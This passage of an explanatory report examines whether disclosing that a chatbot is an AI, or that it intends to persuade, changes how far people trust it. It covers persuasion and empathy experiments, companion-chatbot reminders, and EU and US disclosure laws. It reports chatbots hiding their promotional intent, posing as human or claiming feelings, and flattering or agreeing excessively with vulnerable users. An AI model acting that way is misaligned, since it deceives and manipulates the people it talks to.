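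People may also see the notice and follow the chatbot anyway. In the shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a chatbot promoted books that the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. Without any notice, 61.2% of participants picked a sponsored book. When the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labeled each sponsored book "Sponsored", 55.5% still picked one, and the difference could be due to chance. Participants may have thought a promoted book was harmless. When the researchers instead told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer participants picked a sponsored book (40.7%), but their accuracy in identifying what it had promoted was below 10%.

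The political experiment also required people to chat for at least two rounds. Outside a study, someone who reads that a chatbot intends to change their opinion can close the window. Leaving might protect them completely, or they might miss useful information. On the loan calls, an early notice cut some conversations short, so an experiment that makes everyone stay may miss much of a notice's effect.

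Repetition could weaken the effect too. Every participant in these experiments saw the notice in a single session, when it was new. A person who sees "instructed to change your opinion" above every chat with a shop, a bank and a political party may soon stop reading it. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility, as do Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, but neither team tested it.

### Is less persuasion better calibration?

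The chatbot in the political experiment made 12,681 factual claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used AI models to check them against web sources, and the models rated 95.7% as accurate. The intent disclosure therefore made people less receptive to arguments based mostly on accurate claims, which might seem to make their judgement worse.

But true facts can mislead when someone selects them. Suppose ten facts bear on a policy. Seven of them favour it if the policy is good, and only three if it is bad. A listener with no opinion either way hears three facts, all favourable. If a neutral adviser had picked them at random, the chance of this would be

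good policy: 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 = 29%

bad policy: 3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8 = 0.8%

Three favourable facts are then 35 times as likely if the policy is good, so the listener should become about 97% sure that it is. But a chatbot instructed to promote the policy can find three favourable facts whether or not the policy is good, so the same true facts from that chatbot are no evidence, and the listener should stay at 50%.

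An adviser's purpose can therefore matter a great deal to someone weighing its arguments, in a way that its being an AI does not. In practice the right discount is somewhere between these extremes, because facts differ in strength and the best case for a bad policy is usually weaker than the best case for a good one. Participants who saw the intent disclosure moved about half as far. Moving less was the right change for anyone who had thought the chatbot neutral, but nobody knows whether half is the right amount, because the experiment did not measure how good the 60 policies were.

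People may not discount so carefully. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined decades of experiments on warnings that a persuasive message was coming. Once people had received the message, the warnings generally made them more resistant. One explanation they discuss is that people who expect a challenge on something important think of arguments for their own view and against the other side. Another is that people resist because they dislike being pushed, without thinking about the issue. Neither response depends on whether the message is right.

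Warnings can weaken persuasion towards the truth. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model was instructed to argue for the consensus among economists and remain truthful. Some people first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, with hints about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive. The chatbot corrected their misconception 28% less than it did for people who saw no warning. Among those who had held the misconception strongly, 22% reversed their view after the warning, compared with 34% without it. People who read the warning wrote and argued more, so they had not stopped paying attention.

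This 28% and the 78% reduction that Smith and colleagues found for harmful advice don't show that warnings stop bad persuasion more than good, because the chatbots, topics and warnings were all different. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did not significantly lower trust in AI overall, but their chatbot argued only about contested political issues, and they leave the warning's effect on beneficial persuasion to future work.

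The shopping experiment offers a more direct check, because participants could swap their book for a dollar after learning which titles the chatbot had promoted. If the warning had steered people away from books they would regret, fewer warned than unwarned participants should have changed their minds. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in both groups.

Training may calibrate people's trust better than a notice does. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned how persuasive AI works by playing the part of a language model in training. They showed signs of resisting potentially manipulative persuasion without rejecting all AI persuasion, and they saw an ethical hotel recommendation as more truthful and socially responsible. Researchers could test whether disclosing intent has the same effect by using a mixture of true and false claims, as in the experiment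 proposed earlier for AI labels.

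## Emotional support, companion chatbots and repeated reminders

Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement, or a row with their boss, usually wants comfort more than a correct answer, and comfort may depend on who gives it. If it helps to know that a friend has taken the trouble to listen, the same words will help people less when they know the words come from an AI. A truthful label would then reduce the help people get, as well as their opinion of it.

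### The same words, labelled human or AI

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation, then sent them a reply written by either an AI or a person. They separately varied what they told participants about the source. According to USC (2024), the researchers' university, participants felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it. The two effects were about the same size. AI replies presented as human therefore did better than replies from untrained people, while AI replies labelled truthfully did about as well as those from untrained people.

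Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants read AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, which the researchers attributed to either a human or an AI. They found the "human" replies more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The AI label therefore seems to have reduced some of the emotional benefit as well as the ratings, though how people feel just after reading a message is weak evidence of how they cope the following week.

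Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies with a newer model and 272 people. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. They found the reply very empathic even when they thought an AI had written it, rating its empathy 8.5 out of 10, compared with 9.2 when they thought a person had written it. These ratings come from Zhao's statistical output, but Zhao's summary gives 8.0 and 8.9.

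The lower rating may be reasonable. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* explains it by the effort that empathy takes. A friend who stays up late to listen gives time and energy, and will probably listen again next month. The same words from a chatbot are not evidence of that effort or of future support. Zhao's replication partly fits this explanation. The label clearly lowered ratings of how far the writer shared the participant's feelings and cared about them, but its effect on ratings of how well the writer understood them was smaller and not significant. People seem to have marked the AI down mainly for the qualities it was least likely to have, which is closer to calibration than a general loss of trust would be.

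*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports a weaker effect. In the first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. They scored the quality of AI-written advice 4.13 out of 5 when it was labelled as human-written, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 when it was labelled as AI-written. Across all the advice, including the human-written texts, the label's effect did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. A second experiment with 500 people also found limited evidence of a penalty. But these participants were judging advice meant for somebody else, so they had less reason to mind whether the writer felt real concern.

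### A listener who does not judge

Emotional support sometimes helps more when it is labelled as coming from an AI. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late for work at a bookstore, then played them a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about how this made them feel, then all heard the same recorded message of support. Half thought it came from a coworker and half from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged, and felt less anxious and stressed.

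In a second experiment with 1,099 people, the effect was similar whether the supposed human was a coworker or a stranger on a support hotline. The table compares these results with the others by the gap between the AI and human labels.

| Experiment | People | Effect of the AI label, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | Perceived empathy 0.34 lower |
| Zhao | 272 | Perceived empathy 0.47 lower |
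| Festor and colleagues, AI-written advice | 641 | Perceived quality 0.23 lower |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, first experiment | 600 | Fear of judgement 0.44 lower, anxiety 0.57 lower |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, second experiment | 1,099 | Fear of judgement 0.34 lower, anxiety 0.30 lower |

Rubin and colleagues found that the AI label made people feel worse, while Raveendhran and Foulk found that it made them feel better. One possible explanation is that someone who has just been told off dreads another person's opinion, while someone who is lonely wants it, but no experiment here tested that directly. Raveendhran and Foulk collected these data in 2021, before ChatGPT, from participants who only imagined the incident. But when people discussed real incidents in 2023, they again feared judgement less with an AI than with a human. These findings don't show that support from a human or an AI was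 better than no support.

Given a choice, people mostly prefer a human to an AI. Rubin and colleagues found this among participants looking for emotional engagement, and *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) found it even though participants rated the AI's empathy higher. Ong and colleagues call this combination a paradox in their 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*. The preference is also a reason for disclosure that doesn't depend on calibration, because people can act on it only if they know whether they are talking to a human or an AI.

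### Closeness to a partner labelled as an AI

These experiments used a single message, but Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied the start of a relationship in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. German students spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was. Real people had prepared some of the partners' answers in advance, and an AI playing a student had prepared the others. Participants then chose one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner.

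Among the 334 people in the comparison of labels, those who believed their partner was an AI scored 3.72 for closeness, and those who believed it was human scored 4.17. Both groups grew closer to their partner during the exchange, but closeness rose roughly 15% less with the AI label (about 1.03 points) than with the human label (about 1.21). The students also wrote less to a partner they thought was an AI, 182 words instead of 198, but used a similar proportion of words about themselves, their feelings and other people.

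People may respond to a label they don't believe. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment by Warren-Smith and colleagues in which 22 people talked to two identical scripted chatbots. One was introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. The size of the effect is very uncertain with so few participants, and the friendlier name may have contributed. The earlier formula for a label's effect includes only beliefs about the partner, but this result suggests that the introduction matters too.

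### Knowing it is a machine

Researchers noticed long ago that people respond socially to programs even when they know they are programs. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, warned that it easily created an "illusion of understanding". He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. In 2000, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people apply social habits such as politeness to computers "mindlessly". If these habits are automatic, someone can be polite to a computer without believing it has feelings, so correcting people's beliefs won't necessarily change their behavior.

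Users of companion chatbots choose a product that its maker advertises as an AI. Because they already know they are talking to an AI, a label has almost no effect according to the earlier formula. *Beyond humanism*, an article on relations between humans and chatbots, notes that users who know they are conversing with a computer can still feel they are talking to "someone". Companies encourage this feeling. Replika, one of the best-known services, has described its product as "The AI companion who cares".

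Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo studied Replika users. In an interview for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius said that users formed long-term friendships and romances with the chatbot while fully aware of what it was. She added that people can know something isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient.

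Knowing that a companion is an AI also doesn't tell people whether their conversations are private or how much weight to give its agreement, and both matter in deciding how far to rely on it. Campos-Castillo points out in Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, that people confide in chatbots because they expect no teasing or gossip, but companion services lack the legal duties of confidentiality that bind therapists. A user may wrongly assume the conversation is private, even if they are right that the chatbot won't think less of them. They may also take the chatbot's agreement as a sign that they are right when it agrees with nearly everyone. A notice about privacy or excessive agreement would address these errors more directly than an identity disclosure does.

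### The argument against reminders

New York requires companion chatbots to repeat their disclosure at least every three hours, and to say that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". California has a similar law that focuses on minors. In a February 2026 opinion paper, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that such notices may fail or cause harm. The paper reports no new experiment, so its argument depends on how well earlier research supports each step.

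They start from the claim that users already know what they are talking to. The evidence is mainly what users of companion chatbots say about themselves, and the claim is probably true of most adults who download such an app. It doesn't hold for everyone, though. The retired chef who set off to meet Meta's "Big sis Billie" had asked repeatedly whether it was real.

They also argue that knowing does not prevent attachment. Studies of attached users show that people can become attached to a chatbot they know is an AI, but these studies don't measure how many other users were put off by knowing. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 users would become attached if they took the chatbot for a person, and 100 if they knew it was an AI. Knowing would then prevent a third of attachments, yet everyone in the second group who became attached would know it was an AI. Kleinert and colleagues varied what people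 believed and found that the AI label slightly reduced closeness. However, the label was news to those participants, while a reminder repeats something the user has already heard.

Reminders could deepen attachment to a chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues that people confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human, and that confiding brings them closer to it. Raveendhran and Foulk's findings on fear of judgement support the first claim, but participants wrote less to the partner introduced as an AI in both the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues and the small one that Dolan describes. Campos-Castillo cites decades of research for the second claim. In the conversations that Kleinert and colleagues analysed, however, people felt closer to their partner when the partner revealed more, but not significantly closer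 when they revealed more themselves.

This step is also in some tension with the claim that users already know they are talking to an AI. If they do, a reminder can make them confide more only by bringing that fact back to mind. But if doing so can change how much people confide, it might also weaken their attachment. Anyone making this argument needs a reason to expect the harmful effect and not the helpful one, and only a trial of reminders could settle that.

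The claim that reminders cause distress has better support. Some users say their companion comforts them but that they are sad it is artificial, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius told Kokal that Replika users were especially upset when the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion, and that some described feeling suicidal. Extending this finding to scheduled notices is an inference. A banner that appears every three hours is much less shocking than a sudden change in a companion's personality. A reminder in the companion's own voice, in the middle of a user's confession, might come closer.

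The most serious concern is that a vulnerable person who is told that their companion does not exist in this reality may want to leave this reality to join it. This concern rests on very few cases, including a young person's last message before suicide. Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who died after regular conversations with chatbots and had written in their notebooks about "shifting" to another reality, a term from an online community. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether stress and mental illness caused both. These cases are a reason to study reminders carefully, but they can't show that reminders raise the risk.

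Both researchers object to scheduled reminders for people who already know they are talking to an AI, without evidence about when to send the reminders and when to withhold them. Neither objects to chatbots being honest about what they are. Laestadius says chatbots should never lie about this, and wants a ban on marketing that leaves it ambiguous.

### The case for reminders

The argument that users already know they are talking to an AI is weakest for children, who may be less sure what an AI is and whether it can care about them. Kokal notes that an expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to build in notifications. The Association for Psychological Science reports that 13% of American adolescents have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. In the same article, Ong, the lead researcher on the review, worries that people who always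 turn to an AI won't learn to handle problems themselves. That is a reason to limit adolescents' dependence on companion chatbots, but it doesn't show that reminders would reduce it.

Long sessions are another argument for repeated reminders. Someone who read "AI" at the start may, after hours of talking to a companion that says it loves them, believe or half believe something different. A reminder during the session can address that change, which a single notice at the start can't do. It also interrupts the conversation, which may be enough to make someone who has been typing since midnight stop. Under a three-hour rule, a six-hour session would include about two reminders and a twenty-minute chat probably none. Reminders therefore go mostly to the heaviest users, who may have the most to gain from an interruption and may include the isolated people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

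Delusional beliefs are the most serious case. Luria's *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* (2025) describes news reports of "AI psychosis" and of deaths that followed conversations with chatbots. *Technological folie à deux*, an article on feedback loops between chatbots and mental health, explains that users may misjudge what they hear because they underestimate how readily chatbots agree with them and take fluent, confident language as a sign of accuracy.

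A reminder may help someone who believes that the chatbot is a person trapped in a computer. It will probably do little for someone who thinks their neighbours are spying on them and whose chatbot keeps agreeing. They may already know that it is an AI, and even consider it more objective for that reason. A warning that chatbots tend to agree with users would be more relevant. Similarly, people resisted a persuasive chatbot when they learned its purpose, but not when they learned it was an AI. Even a warning about agreement may not change a fixed delusion.

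The companion may also contradict a reminder that the AI can't feel human emotion, for example by saying it missed the user all day. Regulators could prevent this by forbidding companions to claim feelings, but that would also remove much of what many users came for.

### What a trial of reminders would have to measure

Campos-Castillo told Higley in February 2026 that there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. Laestadius told Kokal that evidence is hard to get, partly because the people of most interest are in emotional crisis. Researchers can't easily reproduce such a crisis in a laboratory or get ethical approval to study it, and the companies hold the data on real conversations.

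A useful trial would randomly assign users of a companion service to different reminder wordings and intervals, and follow them for months. One group could read "You are talking to an AI" and another could read New York's sentence about emotion. A third could read only "You have been chatting for three hours", to separate the effect of the interruption from that of the message. Some reminders could appear in a banner and others in the companion's voice. The researchers would measure attachment, time spent chatting and distress, and report the results separately for people who were lonely at the start, because an average could hide harm to them.

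University researchers could run the part on attachment. If reminders reduced it by 0.24 standard deviations, about as much as the AI label reduced closeness among the German students, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect would be

n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.24)² ≈ 272

A repeated notice probably has a smaller effect than a first one. If the effect were half as large, the trial would need about 1,090 people per group to detect it.

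Rare harms need far more people. Suppose that one user in a thousand has a crisis during the trial, and that reminders raise this to 1.2 in a thousand. The number needed per group is then

n = 2.8² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0012 × 0.9988) / 0.0002² ≈ 431,000

Only the largest companies have that many users. Laestadius would like them to share data with researchers and commit to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

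State laws that require reminders could also help researchers measure their effects. If a company adds reminders only in those states, researchers could compare changes in use and distress there with changes among the company's users elsewhere. The comparison would fail if the company introduced reminders everywhere at once or changed its chatbot at the same time.

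## What the disclosure laws require

The European Union has the broadest disclosure duty, which covers almost every AI system that converses with people. American state laws are mostly narrower. California first regulated bots that deceive buyers and voters, and since 2025 a dozen states have passed laws on companion chatbots.

### Who has to disclose in the EU

Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the consolidated text, which requires providers to design any system meant to interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's guidelines, but Article 50(1) binds companies with or without them. The Commission approved the guidelines' content on 20 July 2026 but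 made them applicable only from formal adoption, once the translations were ready. By 5 November, its website described them as adopted.

The duty in Article 50(1) falls on providers. A company that sells a chatbot under its own name is a provider, and so is a public authority that builds one for its own use. Companies outside the EU are also bound if people in the EU use their system's output, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. Releasing a system under an open-source licence does not remove the duty. A business that only uses a chatbot bought from another company is a deployer and does not have this duty. The provider has to build the system so that people are informed whoever deploys it.

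This should reduce the number of deployers who forget to add a label, because the notice comes with the product. It does less about the problem, found in research, that deployers' instructions can stop a chatbot from admitting that it is an AI. The Commission says that a company becomes a provider if it modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. A line in the system prompt that names the chatbot Jane is a much smaller change, so the company that writes it may remain a deployer. The makers of the underlying models, who are best placed to train a chatbot to answer honestly, are only encouraged to help unless they also provide the chatbot.

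Article 50(1) covers two-way exchanges between an AI system and a person. It doesn't cover out-of-office emails, or replies that an employee drafts with AI, reviews properly and sends. But a company can't avoid the duty to disclose just because an employee could step in. The telecommunications company whose staff intervened in 61% of chats would still have to disclose the replies its chatbot sent on its own.

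### When and how to disclose

People must receive the notice no later than their first interaction with the system. A lender in the EU could not wait until after the sale to disclose that its bot is an AI, as one group of bots did in the loan experiment. For phone calls, the Commission recommends a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone can accompany the statement but is not enough alone.

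Several common practices also fall short when a company uses nothing else:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions, or a watermark that only software can detect
- the word "assistant", which could describe a person
- "Services on this website use AI", because it does not identify which conversation is with an AI
- "this system uses LLMs", which names a technology without explaining what the user is dealing with

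A notice also fails if people can easily miss it in normal use, which researchers could measure by asking people what they saw. Only about a quarter of those who saw the pizza company's bot call itself a chatbot later picked out that greeting, while nearly everyone remembered the card shown before the political chat. The guidelines don't specify how many people must notice, but a regulator could reasonably doubt that a single word in a greeting is enough for everyone.

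The rules on voice are looser. A bot that sounds human must give a clear notice, but the guidelines do not forbid it from hesitating or saying "um" afterwards. YunYou's freight bot announced itself as "AI customer service" and then as "the dispatcher". The first phrase might comply, but a regulator could still object to the second as misleading, because providers are supposed to avoid deception throughout the interaction.

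### One notice or several

The Commission expects one prominent notice before a person's first interaction to be enough in most cases. Elsewhere it asks for at least one notice at the start of an interactive session, which leaves some doubt about whether a customer who returns a month later must be told again. A phone line that can't recognise returning callers would have to give the notice on every call.

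Reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier settings. These include systems that interact with children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and AI companions to which users may become attached. They also include advice on money, insurance, law and health, and complaint handling. Complaints are a large part of ordinary customer service, so this exception to the one-notice rule may be wide.

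The Commission does not say how often providers should remind people that they are talking to an AI. It asks providers to fit reminders to the context and to avoid banner blindness, where people stop reading notices they see too often. This is sensible because nobody has established which interval works, but a provider cannot tell from it whether hourly reminders are too frequent or not frequent enough.

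Providers must also make sure people are told what the system is whenever they ask, or when the conversation suggests they are likely to be confused about it. The second requirement goes further than the disclosure on request that Gausen and colleagues propose, since it could reach people who never ask. For example, a user who tells an AI companion that they are packing a bag to visit it is showing a strong sign of confusion. Recognising such signs reliably is a harder engineering problem than answering "Are you a human?", and the guidelines prescribe no method.

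AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, must disclose that they are artificial and also "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If an agent emails a plumber to arrange a repair, the plumber should learn that an AI wrote the message and which customer it is acting for. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will contact people should instruct it to identify itself wherever contact is reasonably likely. Agents should also remind their own users that they are dealing with an AI at key steps, such as when the agent asks for authorisation.

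Naming the customer gives the other side some idea of whose interests the agent serves, which a plain AI label does not. But it reveals less than an intent disclosure, because a seller may know that an agent works for a particular buyer without knowing that the buyer has told it to invent a rival offer.

The duties to answer truthfully and to name the principal both add detail to the Article's short requirement that people be informed they are interacting with an AI. The duty to name the principal seems more open to challenge, because a customer's name does not show whether someone is interacting with an AI. If a provider contests a fine on this point, the Court of Justice may read the Article more narrowly than the Commission does.

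### When it is obvious

A provider does not have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The phrase describes the average consumer in EU consumer law. The provider has to work out who is likely to use the system, including people it did not target, and then consider what an average member of that audience would realise. It must be able to demonstrate its conclusion.

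An ordinary reading of "average" could leave many people deceived. About a third of HeartBot's users thought they had texted a human, but the average user did not. The Commission reduces this risk by allowing the exception only when an average user would have "almost no doubt left" that they are talking to an AI. It adds that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise when they are talking to one.

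| Obvious, so no notice needed | Not obvious, so notice needed |
|---|---|
| A code-review chatbot available only to professional developers | A helpdesk chatbot whose replies users may take for a person's |
| A computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, if its AI nature is obvious to every user | A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal |

The exception is also unavailable where the public can use a system and its users include vulnerable people for whom it is less obvious that they are talking to an AI. A general-purpose chatbot will therefore find it hard to qualify, even if 98% of adults recognise it as an AI, as they did in the political persuasion experiment. By the earlier formula, the notice will hardly change the average user's reliance. It may still matter a great deal to someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef who believed that Meta's chatbot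 was waiting for him in New York. A single notice is a small burden, so the Commission's strict reading is defensible as a protection against deception, but it is unlikely to calibrate many people's trust.

A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent. It does not cover police chatbots that the public uses to report crimes.

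The Act also exempts systems that scientists build and use only for research. The Commission's example is a test of whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one. Researchers in the EU could therefore run the missing experiment on disclosure and wrong advice without telling half the participants that they are talking to an AI. A company probably couldn't do the same with real customers, because the separate exemption for testing products before sale does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

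### Fines and supervision in the EU

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For example, a company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized businesses, so the maximum for a start-up with turnover of €2 million is €60,000. Regulators must also consider how serious the breach was and whether it was negligent or deliberate.

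National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that the Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the chatbot and its underlying model, or when the AI is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, including people who never interacted with the chatbot.

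Existing chatbots had no grace period for this duty. The EU gave some providers extra time, until 2 December 2026, but only to add machine-readable marks to generated content.

EU consumer law can require a notice even where the AI Act does not. If someone subscribes to a virtual coach, the fact that it is an AI may be an essential characteristic of the service. The seller must disclose essential characteristics before the contract is binding, even if they seem obvious.

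### California's law on deceptive bots

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, in force since 1 July 2019, prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead a Californian about the bot's artificial identity. It applies only if the user of the bot also intends to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

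These conditions must all be met, which excludes many of the cases in the research. The University of Zurich's bots on Reddit argued about opinions, without selling anything or campaigning in an election. "Big sis Billie" invited a man to an address, which is neither a sale nor a vote. A lender that hid the fact that its web chat agent was a bot would also have a reasonable defence if the loan was real and the bot described it accurately, because it would have deceived the customer only about who was talking.

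Individuals cannot sue under California's bot law itself, though regulators and plaintiffs may try to use the state's unfair competition law, according to Mondaq's *California's new bot law prohibits use of undeclared bots*. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the bot law, but a committee held the bill back in August 2025.

### Companion chatbots in twelve states

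Tobey, Carr and Atleson, lawyers who advise companies on AI, compare the newer state laws in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI, and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

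All of these laws except Hawaii's exempt business uses or other narrow functions, so they don't cover the typical sales or customer service bot. Most cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship. New York's definition is especially demanding. Under *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, a chatbot counts as a companion only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters.

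The rules on notices differ more than the shared topic suggests.

| State | Adults | Users known to be minors | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Notice at the start, once a day at most, and at least every three hours | The same | November 2025 |
| California | Notice only if a reasonable person would be misled | Notice always, and a reminder at least every three hours | January 2026 |
| Washington | Clear disclosure, and the chatbot may not claim to be human | The same ban | 2027 |

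Tobey and colleagues do not give a reminder interval for Washington. They describe its ban on chatbots claiming to be human as the furthest-reaching, because similar bans in several other states protect only minors. The ban addresses cases where a chatbot contradicts a truthful label.

New York's rule, *§ 1702. Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires a notice stating that the user "is not communicating with a human". The enacted text does not require the notice to say that an AI cannot feel human emotion, though some descriptions of the law say it does. The reminders apply only to continuing interactions, so someone who spends seven hours in twenty-one short chats might see only the opening notice, if each chat counts as a new interaction.

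New York's aim also differs from the Commission's. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), the state lawmaker Alex Bores accepts that users know the companion is an AI but says they start to treat it like a human. He expects the reminder to interrupt their growing attachment, though there is little evidence yet on whether it does. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day of violation, or about $5.5 million for a company that omits the notices for a year.

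The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion chatbot is human. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires one for everyone unless it is obvious that the chatbot is an AI. If a reasonable person would be unsure, the EU therefore requires a notice and California does not.

An earlier draft of the Californian bill was closer to New York's law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it would have required a notice for all users at the start of a conversation and every three hours, but legislators later narrowed this. Companies may still disclose more than the final text requires. In *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law firm Skadden tells its clients that the statute does not explain how to apply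 the reasonable person test, and suggests disclosing even where many users would realise they are talking to an AI.

For users the company knows are minors, the three-hour reminder must also tell them to take a break. Because the reminder both interrupts users and tells them they are talking to an AI, a simple before-and-after comparison could not separate the two effects. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis procedures and how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will reveal little about the reminders' effects, because they may include only the items the law lists, and reminders are not among them.

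Under California's law, a person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law instead leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

Several of the twelve states also forbid AI companions to present themselves as mental health professionals, and Colorado's law extends this to other licensed occupations, including dietitians and attorneys. These rules address the calibration of trust more directly than an AI label does, because they target false claims of competence like those in Diep's tests.

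### New York's ban on human-like companions for minors

On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that regulates how AI companions behave as well as their disclosure notices. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bars operators from providing minors with twelve "unsafe AI companion features". One is any output suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. Others include flattery, personal opinions, and the use of personal information that the child shared more than twelve hours earlier.

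The older law allows an AI companion to claim feelings, even though this contradicts its reminders that it is an AI. The new law forbids such claims and much of the behaviour that makes them believable. Its ban on flattery also addresses excessive agreement, which an identity notice does not.

The ban may eliminate some harmless uses. It extends to suggesting that the chatbot is a fictional human character, so a homework tutor that answers as Napoleon seems to be at risk. Chatbots for research assistance are exempt, but only if they can't respond on other topics. The law applies to generative AI systems that hold ongoing conversations and adapt to the user, which would include most general-purpose chatbots as well as companions.

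Adults may still use the banned features, but only after the operator has checked their age by an approved method. Until the attorney general sets detailed rules, an operator can't accept a user's own statement that they are an adult. It must offer at least two ways to check, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data.

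### Federal politics and enforcement

State legislative activity on chatbots is growing quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI and that President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate it. Despite the warning, companies have to comply with state notice requirements unless those are overridden, which generally takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

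In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. The case does not depend on the companion-chatbot statutes. Consumer protection laws can apply to conduct that a chatbot's label does not mention, including what it says to a user who already knows it is an AI.

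## Whether mandatory disclosure protects users or shifts liability

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that people are entitled to know what they are talking to, and that many companies won't tell them unless they have to. Critics argue that a notice mainly protects the company, which can later argue that an injured customer knew they were using an AI. Decided cases only partly support the critics. Disclaimers about errors helped OpenAI win a defamation suit, but no reported decision seems to excuse a company merely because it told people they were talking to an AI. Judges have had few chances to consider that defence because the lawsuits most likely to raise it, over deaths after conversations with chatbots, have often settled or are still pending.

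### The argument for a duty

One argument for mandatory disclosure is that people have a right to know whether they are talking to a person, whatever they do with the knowledge. Someone may want to save their sympathy for humans, or may object to being fooled. Members of r/changemyview were angry to learn that bots had been arguing with them, and their complaint would have been just as valid if the bots had changed no one's mind. If people have this right, a notice can be worth requiring even if it doesn't change how much they rely on the AI.

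The right to know doesn't settle when companies must disclose, however. Answering truthfully on request respects users who ask and spares companion chatbot users who would rather not think about it. But people who are completely fooled never ask, so the right supports one clear notice at the start. It gives less support to a reminder every three hours, because users who already know have had their right respected.

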